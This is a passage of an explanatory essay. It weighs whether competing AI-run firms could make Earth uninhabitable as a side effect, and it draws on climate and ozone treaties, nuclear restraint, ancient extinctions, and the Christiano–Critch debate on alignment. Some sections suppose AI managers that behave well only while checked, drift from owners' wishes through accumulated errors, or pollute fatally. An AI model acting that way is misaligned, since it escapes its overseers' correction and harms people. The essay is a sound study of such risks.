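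Joint action was weaker. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that ignores it breaks no law, and it does not limit how fast anyone may build AI.

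### Whether AI-run monitoring could keep up

AI systems could make detection and attribution much faster. They could compare satellite images, air samples and delivery records from thousands of sites every hour, and match an unfamiliar gas to the plants that buy its ingredients. Measuring releases at the factory would also avoid the lag before harm appears in the environment. But inspectors would have to know that the substance was dangerous, and the firms would have to let them in or leave traces visible from outside.

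Faster detection wouldn't have shortened the later delays in the Medicare case much. OpenAI knew about the break-in for about a month before it told anyone in the government. Its staff used AI to write parts of the email, according to Antena 3, but that didn't get it sent sooner.

Speed also helps whoever is causing the harm. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. An AI-run firm could likewise redesign a product between inspections.

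AI could even make governments slower to act on these dangers. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that AI systems selecting which information gets attention would steer officials towards visible emergencies, and that institutions would gradually lose the staff and expertise needed to prevent slower-moving dangers. The paper supports this with a simulation, not evidence from real governments. Its proposed remedy, a prevention budget that cannot be diverted to crises, would suit a monitoring agency even if the simulation is unrealistic.

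Governments could save the most time by deciding in advance when plants must close. A law might require every plant that releases a pollutant to close when the pollutant passes 1% of the dangerous level, and to stay closed until the level falls. The slow debate over the rule would then happen while the industry was small, leaving only measurement and enforcement for when the pollutant neared the threshold. False alarms would be expensive, and firms would lobby for a higher threshold. Enforcement would also have to work against plants that generate their own power and repair themselves.

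## Climate change and the ozone layer as precedents

Governments have faced two kinds of worldwide pollution that nobody set out to cause. They phased out almost all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they have not yet got total CO2 emissions to fall. Comparing the two cases gives some idea of which kinds of damage from AI-run firms governments would manage to stop.

### Warming that nobody intends

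Power companies burn coal to sell electricity, and drivers burn gasoline to get to work. They don't intend to heat the planet, and each bears only a tiny share of the damage from their own emissions, like the herders in Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons."

The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 Gt of CO2 from fossil fuels in 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. The fall is uncertain, since Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Deforestation and other changes in land use add 5.1 Gt, bringing the total to 43.3 Gt, up from 42.8 Gt in 2025 and more than in any earlier year. CO2 now makes up 427.7 parts per million of the air, 54% more than before the industrial era.

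The Global Carbon Project also estimates that people can emit another 150 Gt before warming reaches 1.5 °C.

Time left at the current rate: 150 ÷ 43.3 ≈ 3.5 years

This figure also gives a rough estimate of warming so far. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimates that every 1,000 Gt of CO2 warms the planet by about 0.45 °C. Another 150 Gt would therefore add about 0.07 °C, so the world is already about 1.4 °C warmer than before the industrial era.

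A few states and companies account for most of these emissions. China produces 32% of fossil emissions, and the United States, India and the European Union together produce roughly another quarter. The research group InfluenceMap traced 80% of fossil and cement emissions from 2016 to 2022 to 57 producers, many of them state-owned, including emissions from the fuel their customers burned. If one of these producers closed its wells, the others would sell more, much as Critch's walkers reach the restaurant no matter who leads.

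Carbon dioxide causes only part of the damage. Scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research track nine "planetary boundaries", limits meant to keep the Earth close to the conditions in which civilisation developed. The Planetary Health Check (2026) concludes that people have crossed seven of them. Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026) lists four in the high-risk zone: climate change, the decline of living nature, the disruption of nutrient cycles, and synthetic substances. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidity are past their limits but not in the high-risk zone.

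Several of these are resources that run out in Critch's stories. But the number of boundaries crossed is a poor measure of how close people are to dying out. NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* (2026) explains that crossing a boundary raises the risk of large and perhaps irreversible changes but does not necessarily mean immediate catastrophe.

### Why treaties between countries are weak

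A government can force a factory to pay a fine for polluting, but nobody can force a country to pay one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked what a treaty can achieve without such enforcement. He calls a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

His report for the FAO, *The economics of international agreements* (1995), works through an example with ten identical countries. If a country cuts its pollution by q, and all ten together cut theirs by Q, that country's net gain is:

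10 × Q − 0.125 × q²

Each country pays for its own emissions cuts, but the benefits go to every country. A country acting alone cuts by 40, because each further unit would cost it more than the 10 it gains. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another, so each cuts by 40 times the number of members.

| Treaty members | Cut by each member | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total for all ten |
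|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The ten countries together do best if all of them join. But a country that left the full treaty would gain 32,600 instead of 20,000, because it would still benefit from the others' cuts and would save most of the cost of its own. Members keep leaving until only three remain. A fourth country would gain 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out.

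The three-country treaty achieves about 12% of the possible improvement. If there were 200 countries, the same formula would still limit the treaty to three members, and the treaty would achieve about 0.03% of the possible improvement.

Barrett also tried formulas in which each further cut brings a smaller benefit. Under some of these, every country may sign, but when there are many countries, this happens only if full cooperation would barely improve on what they would do separately. Members can punish a country that leaves only by making smaller cuts themselves. One departure among 200 hurts the rest so little that they would reduce their cuts only slightly, which is too little to deter a country with much to gain by leaving. *The biodiversity supergame* (Barrett, 1994) reached a similar result for treaties in which rich countries pay poorer ones to protect wildlife.

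The Paris Agreement of 2015 fits this pattern fairly well. Almost every country joined, each sets its own target, and the United States has left twice without any penalty under the treaty. The news agency dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) reports the UN's latest estimate that returning to 1.5 °C of warming by the end of the century would require greenhouse gas emissions to fall 18% by 2030 and 45% by 2035, compared with 2025. If countries did everything they plan, emissions would fall by at most 8% and 15%.

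Barrett's model leaves out some things that help countries cooperate. Real countries differ, so one that suffers badly from pollution can pay others to stop. Countries can also punish outsiders in other ways, such as refusing to trade with them.

### How governments protected the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed almost ideal for industry because they don't burn, aren't poisonous in normal use, and hardly react with anything. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability was a problem, because CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops.

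CFCs are the closest real precedent for the kind of poison it would take for industry to cause human extinction as a side effect. They were useful to industry, lasted for decades, spread through the whole atmosphere and damaged the ozone layer, which living things need and machines mostly don't. At the peak, the world made only about a million tonnes of them a year.

CFC makers disputed the science for more than a decade. The United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which set no specific cuts, and British scientists reported that each spring a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, shortly before researchers announced firm evidence that chlorine from CFCs was causing the loss. The protocol required countries to halve their CFC use by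 the end of the 1990s, and later amendments turned this into a full phase-out.

Countries have phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the World Meteorological Organization (cited in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén*, 2026). Chlorine from these chemicals over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, according to TRT Haber's *Dünya'nın ozon tabakasındaki delik 2026'da ABD'nin iki katından fazla büyüdü* (2026).

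The size of the ozone hole varies with the weather. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone loss of 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of unusually strong polar winds. It would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000, according to a NASA ozone researcher in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Scientists expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, about a century after the first warning. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that space debris and chemicals used as raw materials for other products could delay recovery by up to a decade.

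Barrett (1999) noted that, in their basic form, protecting the ozone layer and limiting climate change both resemble a prisoner's dilemma. Several things made the ozone problem easier to solve:

- **Few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter.
- **Substitutes.** The same companies could develop replacements and sell them at higher prices, so a ban threatened their profits much less than it would threaten a coal company's.
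- **Trade penalties.** The Protocol barred members from trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. A fund also paid poorer countries' costs.

Barrett's example shows how trade penalties can hold a large treaty together. Suppose each member can impose a fixed loss on an outsider by restricting trade.

What a country gains by leaving the ten-member treaty: 32,600 − 20,000 = 12,600

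Penalty from each of the other nine that cancels this gain: 12,600 ÷ 9 = 1,400

If each member imposes a penalty of slightly more than 1,400, every country does better inside the treaty. Smaller treaties need a smaller penalty from each member to attract the next country, so the treaty can grow from three members to ten. This assumes that restricting trade doesn't hurt the members, but in reality it does. Barrett (2008) also warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended separate but linked agreements for individual gases instead.

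The Montreal Protocol may deserve less credit for the phase-out of CFCs than people usually give it. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that phasing out CFCs would bring the United States benefits worth dozens of times the cost, even if no other country followed. A country that expects such a return doesn't need a treaty to make it act. The Protocol's trade penalties and fund probably mattered more for poorer countries, which had less to gain from quick cuts.

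Climate change lacks most of these advantages. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, and energy goes into almost every product, so a trade penalty is harder to design. The European Union began applying a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods only in 2026. But substitutes have become much better. The Global Carbon Project reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand.

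In the production web, AI might find substitutes faster than human chemists did. But trade penalties, like the registration rule that Arbel and colleagues propose, would work only if governments used them before the firms formed a closed loop.

### What climate change doesn't show

Climate change is good evidence that people can know about damage for decades, have the means to reduce it and still let it grow, but it is poor evidence that such damage ends in extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of climate change causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in 1,000, counting permanent collapse as well as extinction. *Climate Endgame* (2022), by Luke Kemp and colleagues, challenges such optimism, arguing that researchers have studied the worst outcomes too little.

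Projected warming has also fallen. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 emissions report projected about 2.8 °C by 2100 under current policies, compared with 3 to 3.5 °C when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Total CO2 emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before. At the earlier rate, emissions would double in about 41 years, and at the current rate in about 230. Because emissions grew this slowly, people had time to make solar panels almost 90% cheaper. They would have much less time for such improvements if industry doubled every year or two.

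Katz-Rosene (2026) reports in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that emissions are now above all the main baseline scenarios that climate modellers prepared for their next round of projections, including the one labelled "High". This is a reason for caution about the lower projections.

Today's polluters also depend on living people as workers and customers. When people stayed at home in 2020, fossil emissions fell by about 5%, and oil emissions are falling by 1.9% in 2026, probably because of the energy shock from the conflict with Iran. If warming killed enough people, emissions would collapse with the economy. A closed loop of AI-run firms wouldn't have this limit because it wouldn't need human workers or customers, so we can't tell from a century of human-run industry how bad its pollution would get.

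### Nuclear restraint or climate delay

In the 2021 discussion of Critch's post, Carl Shulman argued that climate change is the wrong comparison. The leading powers regulate companies, have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than imminent extinction, and have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He expected them to act similarly to prevent everyone's death, including that of their own leaders. Reducing emissions mostly helps strangers and future generations, so delay on climate is weak evidence of how leaders would act to save themselves.

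The objection is strong because it explains why the same governments behaved so differently. Within hours, a nuclear war would kill the people who started it, and nobody could doubt the cause. Avoiding it also required little sacrifice on any given day, since neither side had to give up food or electricity to leave its missiles in their silos. Another participant in the discussion added that the number of times people have come close to nuclear war and stopped suggests that something pushes strongly against the worst outcome.

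Shulman's argument holds only if AI advisers are aligned well enough not to lie about the danger and the leading powers can still force everyone else to stop. He also accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident, and estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening their control over technology this century until people died out.

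The nuclear comparison also leaves out the arms race. The superpowers never used their nuclear weapons against each other, but they did build them, and by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 warheads. Most of the danger lay in using the weapons, so stopping at the last moment was enough. In side-effect extinction, the damage comes from building the industry, so governments would have to stop something more like the arms race, which they failed to stop for four decades.

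Slow, deniable harm might also never look imminent. Leaders have had reasonably accurate forecasts of warming since the 1980s but have been slow to act. The first signs of a pollutant from AI-run firms might be a few more miscarriages or failed harvests, which could have several causes. The firms could fund studies pointing to other causes, and people would keep getting cheap goods for as long as action was delayed.

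Governments have sometimes acted on slow, invisible harm. In the 1950s, open-air nuclear tests spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists found some of it in children's teeth. Nobody could identify the people it would kill. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned such tests. The ban needed only three governments to agree, and they could keep testing underground. France and China continued open-air tests for another decade or more.

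Shulman's objection is strongest for damage that people can see and trace, such as the loss of farmland. It is weaker for a chemical that nobody suspects, because an honest AI adviser can warn only about dangers it has thought to look for. People were warned about CFCs 11 years before scientists reported the ozone hole because two chemists happened to ask where the chemicals went after their release.

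## The Great Oxidation and other extinctions caused by living things

Living things changed the air of the whole planet long before people did. About 2.4 billion years ago, single-celled organisms called cyanobacteria began to fill it with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life around them. Geologists call this the Great Oxidation Event, and popular accounts often describe it as a mass extinction. If those accounts are right, it is the oldest known disaster that many competing organisms caused unintentionally through their waste.

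### How the oxygen built up

Photosynthesis uses sunlight to turn carbon dioxide into food, and needs a supply of electrons. Earlier microbes took electrons from dissolved iron, hydrogen or hydrogen sulphide, so the supply of these from volcanoes, hot springs and rocks limited their growth. Cyanobacteria took them from water, which leaves oxygen as a waste product. *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation* (Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that using water raised the output of life on Earth about a thousandfold.

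At first the oxygen didn't stay in the air. Dissolved iron in the sea reacted with it and sank as rust. Methane, hydrogen and other gases used up more, as did minerals on land such as pyrite (iron sulphide). Oxygen could build up only when cyanobacteria made it faster than these reactions used it up.

Kopp, Kirschvink and colleagues (2005), in *The Paleoproterozoic snowball Earth*, modelled this race in the surface ocean, with iron as the main absorber of oxygen and phosphorus as a nutrient that limited cyanobacteria's growth. With a phosphorus supply like today's, oxygen escaped if the sea received more than about one atom of phosphorus for every 50 of iron. The sea now receives one phosphorus atom for every 2 iron atoms from seabed hot springs, or one for every 64 if iron from land is included. Kopp and colleagues think little of the iron on land was reactive at the time, so oxygen should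 have built up soon after cyanobacteria evolved.

Many researchers think it took much longer. Chemical traces in rocks suggest that oxygen production began up to 600 million years earlier, according to *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event*, although the oldest fossils identified as cyanobacteria are only about 1.9 billion years old. In the model in *An early origin of oxygenic photosynthesis delays the Great Oxidation* (Horne, Goldblatt and Kump, 2025), the earlier cyanobacteria appeared, the longer oxygen took to build up in the air.

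The Great Oxidation is dated using sulphur isotopes, which are sulphur atoms of different weights. Most processes sort these isotopes in a fixed way according to weight, but ultraviolet light of very short wavelengths breaks up sulphur dioxide in a way that produces odd ratios. Kopp and colleagues explain that these ratios could survive in rocks only while the air held less than about a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen, because more oxygen would have mixed all the sulphur into one pool. The odd ratios disappear for good between 2.32 and 2.22 billion years ago on one dating, and others put the start of the change as early as 2.45 billion years ago. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* estimates that oxygen rose from a few parts per million at most to about 1% of the air.

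### Whether oxygen caused a mass extinction

*The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* calls the resulting extinction "one of the most disastrous biological events that our planet has ever known", because oxygen damages cells that have no defence against it, and many microbes had none. But the article also says oxygen rose to around 150 millimetres of mercury, almost today's level. If it reached only 1% of the air, its pressure was about 8 millimetres, roughly a twentieth of the article's figure.

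*Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* says evidence of a mass extinction among microbes "remains scant", but still considers mass deaths a reasonable inference. Fossils can't settle the question because microbes rarely leave any, and unrelated kinds often have the same simple shape, such as a thread. Nobody can therefore count the species alive before and after.

*Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* reports far more kinds of microbe in a modern oxygen-free habitat rich in sulphur than in water there that was exposed to oxygen. This suggests that oxygen drives many kinds of microbe out of the places it reaches. But the richer community is still alive, so the comparison can't show how many kinds died out during the Great Oxidation.

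Oxygen may have killed more life by freezing the planet than it did directly. The Sun was dimmer then, and Kopp and colleagues think that methane in the air kept the planet warm. In their account, oxygen turned the methane into carbon dioxide, a weaker greenhouse gas, and the oceans froze almost everywhere. Lava mixed with glacial debris in South Africa solidified about 11 degrees from the equator, which implies ice in the tropics. Normally, when the planet cools, rock weathers more slowly and leaves more carbon dioxide in the air, which steadies the climate over about a million years. In their model, oxygen could have destroyed the methane about that fast, so weathering may not have kept up. Carbon dioxide then took at least 35 million years to build up enough to thaw the planet.

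Researchers still dispute the order of events. Recent work suggests that some oxygen came before the ice, as Kopp and colleagues' account requires. However, Harada, Miura and colleagues (2025), in *Redox Dynamics of the Atmosphere and Oceans*, call the relationship between the two unclear. In their model, the thaw led to much more oxygen over the next one to ten million years. Kopp and colleagues acknowledged that a single evolutionary accident would no longer explain the ice if three earlier glaciations recorded in Canada had also reached the tropics.

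The best evidence of a collapse comes from the end of the Great Oxidation, roughly two billion years ago. Hodgskiss and colleagues analysed crystals of barite, a sulphate mineral, from the Belcher Islands in northern Canada. Sulphate takes some of its oxygen from the air, where the mix of oxygen isotopes depends partly on the rate of photosynthesis. They calculate that photosynthesis fell by more than 80%, even assuming that the amount of oxygen in the air didn't change. In the case they consider more likely, it fell from about 60% of today's level to about 6%. Photosynthesis may have fallen by only a little more than half in the end-Permian extinction, the worst in the fossil record.

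The suspected cause of the fall in output is a shortage of phosphorus. One explanation is that oxygen had been turning pyrite on land into sulphuric acid, which dissolved phosphorus out of the rocks until the most easily weathered rock ran out. Photosynthetic life would then have used up its own supply, like the firms in Case A whose pollution harms themselves. But a fall in output is not in itself an extinction, because every species could survive in smaller numbers. It also came hundreds of millions of years after oxygen first rose, so it isn't evidence that the first oxygen poisoned anything.

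### Trees and the Late Devonian seas

Land plants may have caused later extinctions in the sea. In the Devonian period, from about 390 million years ago, trees with deep roots spread over land where only small plants had grown. In the 1990s the geologists Thomas Algeo and Stephen Scheckler argued that the roots broke up rock and released phosphorus, which rivers carried to shallow seas. Algae multiplied, and their decay used up the oxygen in the water below. Two severe waves of extinction followed, about 372 and 359 million years ago, and coral reefs suffered badly.

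The trees would have gained from breaking up rock, and they didn't need oxygen on the seabed. The Devonian case is therefore closer than the Great Oxidation to the case of firms that ruin farmland they have no use for.

The main difficulty is timing. Forests spread over tens of millions of years, but the extinctions came in much shorter bursts, so something else must have set off each burst. Large volcanic eruptions in Siberia happened at about the same time as the first burst, and some geologists consider them the main cause. The two explanations are compatible if nutrients from the land had already left the seas short of oxygen. *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* lists the Late Devonian and the Late Ordovician among extinctions with a biological cause, but Algeo is one of its authors, so it isn't independent support.

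### Microbes and volcanoes at the end of the Permian

The end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, eliminated more than 90% of species in the sea and 75% on land, according to *Nickel isotopes link Siberian Traps aerosol particles to the end-Permian mass extinction*. Most researchers attribute it to the Siberian Traps, vast eruptions that began roughly 300,000 years earlier. Rothman, Fournier and colleagues (2014), in *Methanogenic burst in the end-Permian carbon cycle*, proposed that microbes caused much of the damage.

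Rothman and colleagues base their argument on carbon isotopes in rocks from China and Austria. For about 100,000 years before the extinction, carbon from dead organisms entered the sea at an increasing rate, and they calculate that the added carbon grew at least exponentially. A single eruption would have added carbon quickly and then more slowly, and scattered gas vents would have added it at a steady rate. A microbe spreading through a new food supply would have produced the accelerating growth they found.

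They identify the microbe as *Methanosarcina*, which makes methane from acetate, a product of rotting matter on the seabed. It belongs to the archaea, a group of microbes distinct from bacteria, but it acquired genes from a bacterium that let it activate each molecule of acetate with half the energy other methane-makers need. Other microbes would have turned the methane into carbon dioxide, using up oxygen. *Methanosarcina* also needs nickel, and nickel levels in South China's sediments rose sharply just before the extinction, probably because of the Siberian eruptions.

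The genetic date is weak evidence. Rothman and colleagues estimate that the ancestor of these microbes lived 240 million years ago, give or take 41 million. That range includes both the end-Permian extinction and the end-Triassic extinction about 50 million years later. The carbon curve is better evidence, but it depends on sediment having settled at a constant rate. If sediment settled more slowly as the extinction approached, a steady change would look like an accelerating one. The Austrian rocks give a similar curve, which makes that error less likely.

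Volcanoes could also have supplied the carbon. Rothman and colleagues' explanation requires 7,000 to 14,000 Gt of carbon. *High temperature methane emissions from Large Igneous Provinces* estimates that magma heating buried oil probably released more than 10,000 Gt of methane, without any microbes.

Carbon in the methane: 10,000 Gt × 12 ÷ 16 = 7,500 Gt

The volcanic explanation is stronger because volcanoes alone could account for the nickel, the warming and enough carbon, whereas the microbes would have needed the volcanoes as well. *Global nickel anomaly links Siberian Traps eruptions* treats microbes as a possible additional source of methane. Rothman himself said in a 2014 news release from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Methane-producing microbes may be responsible for the largest mass extinction*, that the evidence did not conclusively prove that microbes were responsible.

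### Gaia and Medea

In the 1970s the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, that living things and their surroundings form a self-regulating system that keeps the planet fit for life. In 2009 the palaeontologist Peter Ward proposed the opposite, that life tends to destroy itself, and that extinctions caused by microbes push the Earth back towards a world of microbes. He called this the Medea hypothesis, after the mother in Greek myth who killed her children, and he counts the Great Oxidation among his examples.

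Some evidence suggests that life regulates the atmosphere. Oxygen and methane react with each other, yet today's air contains both, and *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* takes this as a sign that life may control their levels. The presence of both gases shows at least that life keeps replacing them, but not that it keeps them at safe levels. *Co-evolution of primitive methane-cycling ecosystems and early Earth's atmosphere and climate* models the early Earth and finds that chemical reactions between air and rock, rather than life, steady the climate by absorbing most of the effect of methane-making microbes. In the same model, the later evolution of microbes that consume methane can set off a global glaciation.

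Ward's examples show that a new form of life can disrupt the planet, but the doubts about the Great Oxidation and the Permian weaken his claim that this has repeatedly caused mass extinctions. Life's recovery each time is also weak evidence for Gaia, because nobody would be here to study a planet where life hadn't recovered.

Which hypothesis is correct makes only a limited difference to people facing AI-run industry. Even if natural feedbacks do keep the Earth habitable, the rock weathering that steadies the climate takes about a million years, and it could leave a planet that suits bacteria but not people.

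### How well the comparison fits AI-run firms

Few writers on AI have used these cases. Critch and Russell use a similar example, an algal bloom, which illustrates sudden harm better than the Great Oxidation does because it happens within weeks. But a bloom is local and ends when the nutrients run out, whereas oxygen spread through the whole atmosphere and stayed.

The Great Oxidation, like the production web, involved a vast number of separate, competing actors. If some cyanobacteria had died, others would have grown in the same water, so no single cell mattered, just as no single walker matters on the way to Critch's restaurant. The organisms that oxygen harmed had no way to stop the cyanobacteria, like the people in Case B who have no money, shares or courts. Oxygen was also a by-product of the cyanobacteria's growth, as pollution is of a factory's production.

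However, cyanobacteria were less able to limit the harm they caused than a firm is. They couldn't split water without releasing oxygen, so releasing less would have meant giving up nearly all the growth from their new method. A firm can often build on other land or switch to a different chemical, and the cost may be small.

The cases also differ greatly in speed:

| Change | Time it took |
|---|---|
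| Photosynthesis collapses after the Great Oxidation | Less than 39 to 90 million years |
| Oxygen destroys the methane that warmed the Earth, in Kopp and colleagues' model | As little as 1 million years |
| Carbon enters the sea before the end-Permian extinction | About 100,000 years |
| Species die out fastest at the end of the Permian | Within 20,000 years |
| Solar panels cover the world's cropland, if industry grows as fast as Binder thinks possible | About 10 to 13 years |

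Microbes that divided once a month would have had 12 million generations in a million years, enough time to evolve defences against oxygen. People would have less than one generation to adapt, so they would have to do it with technology. Oxygen, which is on Critch's list of threatened resources, started out as a waste product that some of the microbes' descendants, including humans, came to depend on.

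Unlike microbes, people could measure a pollutant, forecast its level and act before it became lethal. AI-run firms could make the same forecast, but it would give them no financial reason to stop polluting if the harm fell only on people.

AI managers' foresight could also make refuges less safe. Microbes that couldn't tolerate oxygen survived where it didn't reach, and the deep oceans lacked it until about 580 million years ago, according to *Dating phototrophic microbial lineages with reticulate gene histories*. Such microbes still live in mud, deep rock and animal guts. Cyanobacteria need light, so they could never move into the deep sea or the mud. Machines could work almost anywhere people might shelter, and AI managers could plan to expand into those places if they found a use for them.

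People could build their own shelters, with filtered air and indoor crops, which no microbe could do. But those shelters would have to keep one particular species alive. The microbes that oxygen poisons survived as a group of many species, and nobody knows how many others died out.

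## Human owners, aligned AI and governments as safeguards

Cyanobacteria had no owners who could order them to stop. AI-run firms would probably start out with human owners, who breathe the same air as everyone else. The main objection to the scenario is that such people wouldn't let their own property kill them. It has five premises:

1. People own the firms.
2. The owners want to live, and would give up some profit to do so.
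3. Each firm's AI managers would see the danger and warn the owners.
4. Governments can force firms to stop, even if the owners don't care.
5. Keeping people alive costs little compared with what the firms produce.

Owners and governments are separate safeguards, and both have to fail for everyone to die. They might fail together, though, because officials would probably rely on much the same AI systems as the owners.

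At the electricity price assumed earlier, solar panels covering all the world's cropland would generate about $42 trillion worth of power a year. An economy 44 times today's size would produce about $4,700 trillion a year, so a 1% tax would raise enough to outbid solar firms for all of that cropland. But crops and pasture take up more than a third of the world's land, so even if feeding people were cheap, firms could still want the land they live on.

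### What an aligned chief executive would decide

In the 2021 discussion of Critch's post, Paul Christiano accepted that successful firms would automate fully, trade with one another and produce about as efficiently as they could, but he didn't see why this should hurt their shareholders. He asked Critch to describe the decisions an aligned AI chief executive would make as its company stopped benefiting people.

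Christiano could think of two answers. The chief executive might no longer be aligned, because an aligned one handed control to one that wasn't. Or it might want to help people but have to invest nearly everything to survive. In the second case, he asked why it couldn't build up resources as fast as its rivals and still let the shareholders decide how to use them.

Two steelmakers that reinvest all their income for ten years grow equally fast during those years, even if one of them then starts spending 1% on food for its owners. Spending on people puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage only while it does so, so a firm that can put off helping people loses very little. Christiano also pointed out that the machines in Critch's story still build factories and supply electricity. If food ran desperately short, an aligned system should put the same effort into getting food.

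This argument is strong for food and fairly strong for farmland, since a firm can take solar panels down again. It is much weaker for a long-lasting poison, because a firm that waits ten years to stop releasing one has already put ten years' worth into the air.

Critch answered with his example of the board that drops its check-ins. By the time food runs short in his account, the firms have made so many trade-offs their directors disliked that they have drifted far from what people want. Critch also thought companies would adopt AI systems once they were reliable enough to help the companies' own stakeholders compete, a lower standard than being safe for everyone when thousands of firms use them at once.

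Another participant noted that companies already maximise the value of their shares, which is not the same as benefiting shareholders. An AI chief executive ordered to raise the share price could follow that order perfectly without ever considering whether the shareholders had air to breathe. The shareholders could change the order, but they would first have to notice the problem.

### How small errors add up

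Critch objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. Numbers very close to 1 behave differently from 1 when a system makes many decisions:

1^1,000,000 = 1

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

If each decision has a one in 10,000 chance of departing from the owners' wishes, the second figure is the chance that none of a million decisions departs from them. It is not the chance that the firm stays harmless, since most departures would be trivial, such as ordering the wrong paint.

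The arithmetic is more worrying if each decision removes 0.01% of the remaining alignment. After 1,000 decisions, 90% is left, after 10,000 about 37%, and after 100,000 almost nothing. A check that fully restored alignment every 1,000 decisions would keep it at 90% or above. But a firm that makes a million decisions a day makes 1,000 in about 86 seconds, which is too fast for a human board to do the checking. Other AI systems would have to do it, and their alignment would also be a matter of degree.

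The direction of the errors also matters. Suppose each one shifts the firm's conduct by 0.01%. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel, and a million of them change its conduct by roughly 10%. If they all favour production, the firm's original aims are gone after 10,000. Competition would push errors in a common direction, because managers look for mistakes that lose money and may never notice those that save it.

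Critch allowed that a system close enough to perfect alignment might correct itself the rest of the way, though he doubted this would work from very far away. His arithmetic is therefore a good argument for frequent checks, but it does little to show that disaster is inevitable.

### Whether this is ordinary misalignment

Christiano called the AI chief executive in Critch's scenario misaligned because it behaves well only while its owner can check and understands that its actions will lead to the owner's death. He said alignment researchers are trying to prevent exactly this kind of system. Critch preferred "imperfectly aligned" but was willing to say "misaligned". Carl Shulman agreed with Christiano that Critch's scenarios were hard to produce without extreme alignment failures of this kind. He thought reasonably effective methods for aligning each system with its own user would remove a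 large majority of the risk.

One participant thought the disagreement might depend on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, but if correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, the problem is much closer to the one Christiano described.

Christiano is right about the owners' own deaths. Human extinction would kill the owners too, and an AI manager that lets its owner die against the owner's wishes isn't doing what the owner wants. Everyone would die only if the owners' AI systems failed them, the owners accepted the outcome, or the owners couldn't stop the other firms.

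He is less right about everyone else. If an owner in one country knowingly lets a plant poison villagers in another, the AI system running the plant can be perfectly aligned with that owner. Billions of people could die this way while the owners survived behind air filters, which would be a catastrophe but not extinction. Better alignment would therefore protect the last survivors more reliably than it would protect most people alive today.

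Calling the problem misalignment also doesn't settle how to fix it. If boards loosen control because their rivals do, a law requiring check-ins at every firm might help as much as better training methods. Critch argued for working on cooperation partly because he expected companies to try to make their AI systems obey them anyway. He said he would change his mind if trillion-dollar technology companies stopped trying.

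### Owners who accept being replaced

The objection also assumes that owners want humanity to survive. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch uses "successionism" to mean accepting machines as a successor species that will bring about human extinction within our lifetimes. He guesses that 1% to 10% of people would tolerate this, including selfish people, misanthropes, people who think of AI systems as humanity's children, and people who love an AI partner enough to find the sacrifice beautiful. People with different motives could work together without discussing them.

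He thinks more than 1% of AI developers feel this way, and perhaps as many as 10%. He bases that estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey. People who casually say that humanity deserves to be replaced might behave very differently if their own children were short of food.

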